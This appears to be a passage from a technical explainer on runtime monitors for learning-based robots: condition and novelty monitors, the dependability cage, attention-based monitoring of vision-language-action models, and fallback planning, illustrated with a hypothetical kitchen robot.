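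That study recommends scoring a stop rule twice, once with the detector's estimates and once with people's true positions, to separate errors in the rule from errors in perception. The runway study amounts to the second test alone. The navigation study also warns that a perfect score can mislead. In an earlier laboratory test with one participant, a rule based only on a person's sideways distance had no misses but gave false alarms in 65% of frames. Both results came largely from the rule's geometry, which ignored how far ahead the person was.

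The reasons behind the aircraft results are more likely to apply to a robot. A detector based on averages over the whole image can miss any change that doesn't alter those averages, whether the camera is on an aircraft or a kitchen robot. A fingerprint on the kitchen robot's lens might affect images as the tape did or as the frosted blur did, so the robot's developers would have to test both. When either of two monitors can reject an image, their unnecessary rejections add up. Developers can compare the combined result with random rejection at the same rate in a few lines of arithmetic.

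Rejecting an image also has different consequences for an aircraft and a kitchen robot. The aircraft may get a usable image a moment later, or it can break off the landing and try again. The kitchen robot can usually stop, which is simpler, but if it stopped for every rejected image at the rates in the runway study, it would rarely finish clearing a table.

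## How can the two be combined on a robot?

A kitchen robot with both monitors needs a rule for what to do when only one raises an alarm. The simplest rule stops the robot when either one does. Other designs give each monitor its own response, use the declared conditions to set the novelty threshold, or add a monitor trained on simulated failures. One robot can use several of these designs.

### One fallback for both monitors

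Suppose both monitors run all the time, either one can stop the robot, and the developers stage 100 spills on the kitchen floor. The condition monitor, which looks for wet floor in the camera image, misses 30 of them, and the novelty detector misses 40. If the misses are independent, the robot drives into about 12 of the spills (0.3 × 0.4 = 12%). If the novelty detector also misses every spill that the condition monitor misses, the robot drives into 30, as many as it would with the condition monitor alone.

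The misses are unlikely to be independent, because clear water on pale tiles is hard for both monitors to detect. Suppose half of the spills are water, and the condition monitor misses 55% of these and the novelty detector 70%. The other half are coffee, and they miss 5% and 10% of these. The overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of spill, the two monitors together miss 38.5% of the water spills and 0.5% of the coffee spills, or 19.5% of all spills. The developers can measure the combined miss rate by running both monitors in the same trials and counting the spills that neither detects.

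Suppose also that the condition monitor stops the robot in 2% of the runs in which nothing is wrong, and the novelty detector in 5%. Together they stop it in 5% of these runs if their false alarms overlap completely, and in 7% if they never overlap. At 40 such runs a day, the robot makes two or three unnecessary stops. The developers can use the 7% in their safety case without knowing how much the false alarms overlap, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the two rates.

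If the robot stopped only when both monitors raised an alarm, it would stop needlessly in at most 2% of ordinary runs but miss at least 40% of the spills. It would also keep moving beside a child if the training data contained many children.

A single fallback is easy to analyse and suits a robot that can stop anywhere without causing harm. Its drawback is the number of stops. The two monitors together rejected more than a quarter of the runway images unnecessarily.

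### A response for each monitor

The two alarms mean different things, so the robot can respond to them differently. When a declared condition fails, the developers no longer have an argument that the robot is safe, so the robot should stop its task. A novelty alarm means only that the reference data contain little that resembles the current input. The kitchen robot could then slow from 0.5 to 0.1 metres per second and send a picture to somebody in the office, who tells it to continue or stop. If nobody answers within a minute, it stops.

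This greatly reduces the time people spend on false alarms. At 40 runs a day and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developers expect two unnecessary novelty alarms a day. If restarting a stopped robot takes somebody three minutes and answering a picture takes ten seconds, the daily total falls from six minutes to 20 seconds.

However, the robot keeps moving while it waits. In 20 seconds at 0.1 metres per second it covers two metres, enough to drive onto the painters' plastic sheet. Slowing down reduces the force of a collision, but boiling water in a cup the robot is carrying could still scald someone. The developers therefore have to make the response depend on what the robot is doing. The robot might slow down if its gripper is empty but stop if it is carrying a hot drink or if the unfamiliar thing lies in its path.

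*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a parcel-delivery vehicle with five driving modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote driving by a person, driving by a person on board, and an emergency stop. In limited autonomy, the vehicle might drive more slowly and keep a smaller zone around itself free of obstacles, because it needs less distance to brake at low speed. Only a remote safety driver can request this mode, because it relaxes a safety limit.

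Their vehicle can trigger an emergency stop by itself, but only a safety driver can release the brake. If a novelty alarm stops the kitchen robot, it could likewise wait for a person to release it, since nobody yet knows what caused the alarm. After a lighting failure, it could resume by itself once the light had been sufficient for long enough. Aniculaesei and colleagues used a state machine to select the mode, so that engineers could verify each transfer of control.

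### The dependability cage

That vehicle belongs to a line of work on the *dependability cage*, a design that researchers at Clausthal University of Technology proposed in 2018. The design combines two monitors. The requirements monitor checks whether the system behaves correctly and safely, assuming its surroundings match the specification. The novelty monitor checks whether training or testing covered the current situation.

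The papers are hard to compare because the names of the two halves have changed. The early papers call the requirements half the "qualitative monitor" and the novelty half the "quantitative monitor", although both compare numbers with thresholds. Rausch and colleagues developed their autoencoder for handwritten digits as a step towards the quantitative monitor. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) renamed the halves the "function monitor" and the "situation monitor". The version that Aslam and colleagues tested on a Volkswagen in 2026 has a "function monitor" and an "anomaly monitor".

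Two delivery-vehicle projects, VanAssist (by Aniculaesei and colleagues) and LogiSmile, built only the requirements monitor. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) describes LogiSmile, which the team demonstrated in Hamburg in 2022. In the demonstration, a large electric vehicle carried parcels to a neighbourhood and a small robot took them through pedestrian areas to customers. The researchers left out the novelty monitor because it was outside the project's focus.

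| Year | Requirements half | Novelty half | What the researchers built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Qualitative monitor | Quantitative monitor | A novelty detector, tested on images of digits and letters |
| 2023 (VanAssist) | Qualitative monitor | Quantitative monitor | The requirements half |
| 2023 (LogiSmile) | Qualitative monitor | Quantitative monitor | The requirements half |
| 2024 | Function monitor | Situation monitor | The requirements half, tested on a model car |
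| 2026 | Function monitor | Anomaly monitor | Both halves, tested separately on a full-size car |

The requirements half is only partly a condition monitor. In VanAssist, it enforced a limit on behaviour, that the vehicle avoid collisions with static obstacles, and a declared condition, that the vehicle operate only while its camera images were valid. It checked the images by measuring their sharpness and rejecting those below a threshold. In the 2024 and 2026 versions, the function monitor only compares the outputs of two perception networks, so it doesn't check any declared condition.

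The 2026 design gives each monitor its own response. If several perception networks disagree, the system drops those that differ from the majority. If the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, the system switches from learned perception to fixed rules. These rules group the points from the laser scanner and recognise vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as cylinders. The vehicle can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

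There is little evidence yet for either response. The test car had only two perception networks, so a majority vote could not settle a disagreement, and an alarm from either monitor triggered an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues had not yet validated the switch to rule-based perception. That switch needs its own tests, because a rule that recognises pedestrians as cylinders may work poorly for somebody lying on the road, the scene that set off the anomaly alarm.

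Other groups have combined similar checks. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that detects pedestrians. Its safety cage has an anomaly detector that compares camera images with the training data, and rules that check, for example, whether the perceived scene is consistent with the laws of physics.

### Declared conditions as context for the novelty threshold

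The declared conditions can also make a novelty detector more accurate. Suppose the kitchen robot's novelty scores on ordinary runs in bright rooms are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. In dim rooms (150 to 300 lux), camera noise raises the mean to 16. Nine in ten runs take place in bright rooms.

A single threshold for bright and dim rooms, set for a 5% false-alarm rate overall, would be about 16. Half of the ordinary runs in dim rooms would cause an alarm, compared with about one in 1,000 in bright rooms. The detector would also miss much of what it should detect in bright rooms. For example, if a dog adds 5 to the score, a typical run in a bright room with a dog scores 15 and causes no alarm.

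With separate calibration, the threshold is 13.3 in bright rooms and 19.3 in dim ones. Each threshold has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and in a typical run the detector now reacts to the dog in both kinds of room. The robot uses its light sensor to choose between the two thresholds. Below 150 lux it needs no threshold, because the condition monitor stops it.

Each context needs its own calibration runs. Distinguishing two levels of light, two types of floor and zero, one or two people nearby gives 12 contexts. At the minimum of 19 runs each for a 5% target, that is 228 runs, and the developers would need many more to estimate the thresholds precisely. They also need to decide in advance how to classify a run in which somebody turns off half the lamps, because the guarantee on false alarms would no longer hold if they chose the context afterwards.

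Separate thresholds also make the two monitors depend on each other. If the light sensor wrongly reports a dim room, the robot applies the threshold of 19.3 in bright light and fails to react to the dog. Because one sensor can cause both monitors to miss a problem, the developers can't treat their misses as independent.

The declared rules can also use the novelty detector's output. For example, a rule could allow the robot to move at full speed only while fewer than 15 of its last 100 runs had caused a novelty alarm, since 15 or more would rarely occur by chance. This rule could reveal a gradual change, such as dirt building up on the lens, even if somebody had dismissed each alarm as harmless.

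### OGAM: tests, a command check and attention

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) also choose the reference for a novelty-style score based on context, in this case the instruction a person gives the robot. They worked with four vision-language-action models, including OpenVLA and π0.5, on ten simulated kitchen tasks.

They first looked for instructions that the models could not follow. Combining phrases such as "put … on …" with the objects in the scene gave 234 possible instructions. They then used *pairwise testing*, which selects a smaller set in which every pair of choices, such as an action and an object, occurs at least once. This left 90 instructions, 87 of which were not among the benchmark's own tasks. A language model classified 24 of the 87 as feasible, and a blind human review agreed with 74 of its 87 labels.

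None of the four models completed any of the 24 feasible instructions. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. In 13 runs it created a hazard nobody had asked for. For example, when told to put the rack in the stove, it switched on the stove and left it unattended.

The runtime system has two parts. Before the robot moves, a language model converts the request into a standard form, such as "move(wine, wine-rack)", and rejects it if it is unsafe or infeasible in the current scene. The system can also warn about combinations that proved unreliable in the tests. This first part resembles a condition monitor, because it compares the request with limits that exist before the run.

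While the robot is running, the system monitors the model's *attention*, meaning how strongly each part of the image influences the next movement. It measures how much of this attention goes to the objects named in the instruction, whichever other object receives the most, all remaining objects, and the gripper. It then compares these four values over time with those from a successful run of a similar instruction, allowing for differences in speed. If the robot should put a bowl in a drawer but the model's attention moves to a plate, the values diverge. The robot stops once the deviation has stayed above the threshold for three seconds.

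Darwish and colleagues tested the attention monitor on reworded versions of the ten original tasks. It stopped 87% to 100% of the failed runs, depending on the model, and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. An ordinary Mahalanobis distance computed from the same four values detected only 44% to 57% of the failures. The 100% figure is for π0.5, which had 11 failures, so the true miss rate for that model could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The measured false-stop rates carry no guarantee, because the researchers used the same successful runs to estimate normal behaviour and to set the threshold.

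The monitor ignores the first two seconds and then needs three seconds of deviation, so it can't react within the first five. A reaction at that point is early enough to prevent many mistakes in a 20-second task, but too late to stop the arm from hitting somebody's hand. The monitor also tended not to detect failures in which the model attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. All the tests were in simulation, and the researchers varied the instructions but not the light, the floor or the people nearby. The detection rates are for the attention monitor alone, so they don't show how much the command check adds.

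### Learning a domain monitor from simulated failures

In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) define the domain as the conditions under which the learned component does not endanger the system. They learn the domain's boundary from failures, rather than taking it from an engineer's specification or the range of the training data. Their monitor uses a sequence of runtime observations to predict whether the system is about to leave the domain. They evaluated the method on a case from automated driving.

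For the kitchen robot, a similar procedure could have five steps:

1. The developers write a requirement for the whole robot, such as "the arm stays at least 20 centimetres from anybody's face".
2. They simulate thousands of runs with different light, floors and people, and mark each moment at which the robot is less than three seconds from breaking the requirement.
3. They train a classifier to predict these moments from readings that the real robot will have. The simulator knows the light at the gripper, but if the robot's only light sensor is on its head, the classifier can't use that value.
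4. They search for simulated runs in which the classifier is wrong, add them to the data and retrain it. This is *counterexample-guided refinement*.
5. They compare the classifier's predictions with the outcomes of new simulated runs, a form of *conformance testing*.

This method can find dangerous combinations of permitted conditions. The classifier might learn to raise an alarm below 220 lux when two adults stand near the arm on a shiny floor, even though all six declared conditions hold. If the classifier is simple enough to read, the developers can add this rule to the declaration and test it with staged exits on the real robot. The rule is then easier to defend in a safety case than an unexplained prediction, because it has a stated reason and test results to support it.

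The result depends on how closely the simulator matches the real world. If its floors never have a film of polish, no simulated run will fail because of one, so the classifier can't learn to predict that failure. Simulated people may also react to the arm differently from real people. The developers can easily show a low miss rate on thousands of simulated failures, but they need separate evidence that real failures resemble the simulated ones.

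The method belongs to a longer line of work. Torfah, Junges and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, had already presented VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for designing and analysing systems with learned components. Torfah, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains*, later moved on to groups of monitors. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, addresses monitors whose sensor readings may be wrong. Such a monitor considers every situation that could have produced the readings and weights the risk in each one by its probability:

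expected risk = Σ P(s | o) · r(s)

Here o is the set of readings, s is a possible situation and r(s) is the risk in that situation. The monitor raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a limit.

Suppose the kitchen robot's floor classifier reports "dry" for 95% of dry floors and 30% of wet ones, and 2% of floors are wet on an ordinary afternoon. After a report of "dry", the probability that the floor is wet is 0.6%. If a cleaner has just been in and half of the floors are wet, that probability is 24% after the same report. If the robot has a one-in-ten chance of slipping on a wet floor, its risk of slipping rises from about 0.06% to 2.4%. With a limit of 1%, the robot would enter the kitchen in the first case and wait in the second.

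### Keeping a fallback available

All of these designs depend on the robot having something safe to do after an alarm. Sinha and colleagues, whose simulated aircraft ran off the runway in the rain, have the controller prepare for this. At every step, it plans both the intended movement and a fallback that doesn't use the learned perception. The fallback must end in a *recovery set*, a set of states where the robot can stay safe using only the measurements that still work. Both plans begin with the same action, so if the alarm goes off at the next step, the robot can follow the fallback it has already computed.

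Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone that has to land if it loses its vision but must not land on a busy road. As it approaches the road, it keeps a landing place on the near side within reach. It slows down, and crosses only once it has found a plan for landing on the far side instead. A drone that looked for a landing place only after losing its vision came down on the road. The simulations used a monitor that detected the loss of vision perfectly, so they demonstrate only the planning.

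For a real monitor, Sinha and colleagues calibrate the threshold on runs in which perception failed. This limits misses, whereas the conformal thresholds described earlier limited false alarms. If the conditions stay the same between calibration and use, the probability that a run stays safe is at least

1 − δ − 1 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of perception failures in the calibration data and δ is a tolerance that the developers choose. With 99 failures and δ = 4%, at most 5% of runs become unsafe. With too few failures, the monitor raises an alarm all the time, since it has no evidence that any score is safe. If the conditions change, the guarantee becomes weaker by an amount that is hard to bound in advance.

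The kitchen robot holding a coffee pot above somebody's lap has the same problem as the drone with the road. If an alarm goes off then, the robot can't safely drop the pot, and standing still leaves the pot above the person. The developers could require that, whenever the robot carries hot liquid, it can set the liquid down on a clear surface within three seconds, using only its joint sensors and a position stored before the alarm. The arm would then have to take a route around the person. The robot's network doesn't plan this way, so a separate program would have to check each proposed movement and block any that would leave the robot without this fallback.

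The method assumes that the measurements used for the fallback are accurate. This assumption is easier to justify when a light-level check has failed, because darkness doesn't affect the joint sensors. When a novelty alarm has an unknown cause, that cause may also affect the sensors the fallback needs, so the developers should choose a fallback that uses as few sensors as possible.

### From an alarm to a changed safety case

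Aslam and colleagues (2024) describe a development cycle for the dependability cage. Engineers build the monitors alongside the system, the monitors record deviations and novel situations during operation, and the engineers use the recordings in the next round of development. Somebody still has to work out what caused each alarm to decide what should change.

Suppose the kitchen robot raises a novelty alarm and saves the images, sensor readings, novelty scores and movements from the ten seconds before and after it. A developer reviews them and chooses one of three outcomes.

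- *A new declared condition.* The picture shows a dog under the table. The developers add "no animals within reach", build a check for it and test the check with staged exits. They also look again at their hazard analysis, because if it overlooked dogs, it may have overlooked other things.
- *New training data.* The robot has reached the tiles with a rug pattern, which the declaration allows. The developers record supervised runs there and retrain the controller if it makes mistakes. They then repeat the tests that the retraining could affect, update the detector's reference data and calibrate a new threshold.
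- *Dismissal.* The alarm came from a balloon tied to a chair well outside the robot's path. The developers change nothing on the robot, but they record their reason, so that somebody can reopen the case if balloons later turn up near the arm.

Each outcome also changes the safety case. Adding an operating condition narrows the context in which the developers claim the robot is safe. New training data require new evidence for that claim, and dismissing an alarm adds a reason why a known circumstance needs no response. If ten robots each made 40 runs a day and 5% of ordinary runs raised a false alarm, the developers would have about 20 false alarms a day to review. At three minutes each, this would take an hour, so the false-alarm rate affects whether the developers keep reviewing alarms.

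A robot should not widen its own domain whenever an alarm turns out to be harmless. The declared domain marks where the developers have evidence of safety, and an uneventful run provides very little. Ten runs without an injury are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an injury in as many as one run in four. If the robot lowered its light limit by 5 lux after every uneventful week, it would accept 50 lux after 20 weeks, although nobody had tested it below 150 lux. The light check would keep passing as the robot worked in darker conditions, because the limit would have been lowered too.

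Children would be a worse case, because each uneventful visit by a child would count as evidence for permitting children, although the reason for excluding them would not have changed. The robot would be working in a new domain while its safety case still contained tests from the old one. The robot could gather recordings and propose a wider limit, but a person should approve it only after new tests and an updated safety argument. Narrowing the domain automatically is less risky if the robot can detect the new boundary and stop safely there, because the earlier tests still cover the remaining conditions.

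### The kitchen robot's monitors

The table combines these designs for the kitchen robot. The limits shown are examples, and a real team would set them from its own tests. The last column uses three claims from the safety case: that the robot is *safe inside* its domain, *recognises exits* from it, and is *safe outside* it. All checks have to pass before the controller starts.

The developers also have to decide which response takes priority. A puddle makes the robot back away, but a child within reach makes it stand still. If both are present, it stands still, because any movement could hit the child. If each of the nine checks other than the novelty score unnecessarily interrupts one run in 500, together they interrupt at most 1.8% of runs, or fewer than one a day. The novelty score adds about two slowdowns a day.

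| Condition | Sensor | Limit that triggers a response | Response | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 150 lux | Light sensors on head and wrist | Below 175 lux for 2 seconds | Stop and keep the cup level; resume after 30 seconds of sufficient light | Recognises exits |
| At most 1,000 lux | Light sensors on head and wrist | Above 975 lux for 2 seconds | Stop and keep the cup level; resume after 30 seconds of permitted light | Recognises exits |
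| Hard floor | Map and floor camera | Floor ahead not recognised as a tested surface | Stop before the edge and ask a person | Recognises exits |
| Dry floor | Floor camera, with wheel slip as a backup | Floor not recognised as dry, or slip above 5% | Back away and ask somebody to wipe the floor | Recognises exits |
| At most two adults within reach | Ceiling camera and laser scanner | Three or more people | Stop the arm until somebody moves away | Recognises exits |
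| No children within reach | Ceiling camera and head camera | Anybody not clearly recognised as an adult | Stop; a person restarts the robot | Recognises exits |
| Working sensors | Time stamps on all readings | Any reading older than half a second | Stop; a person restarts the robot | Recognises exits |
| Fallback available when carrying hot liquid | Joint sensors and stored position of a clear surface | Surface more than 3 seconds away | Block the movement and choose another route | Safe outside |
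| No unexpected contact | Pressure-sensitive skin | Any contact except with the object being handled | Stop the arm at once; a person restarts the robot | Safe inside and safe outside |
| Familiar input | Camera, with the light sensors selecting the threshold | Score above the threshold for dim or bright rooms, each set for 5% false alarms | Slow to 0.1 metres per second and send a picture; stop if carrying hot liquid or after a minute without an answer | Safe inside, by testing whether the training data cover the domain |
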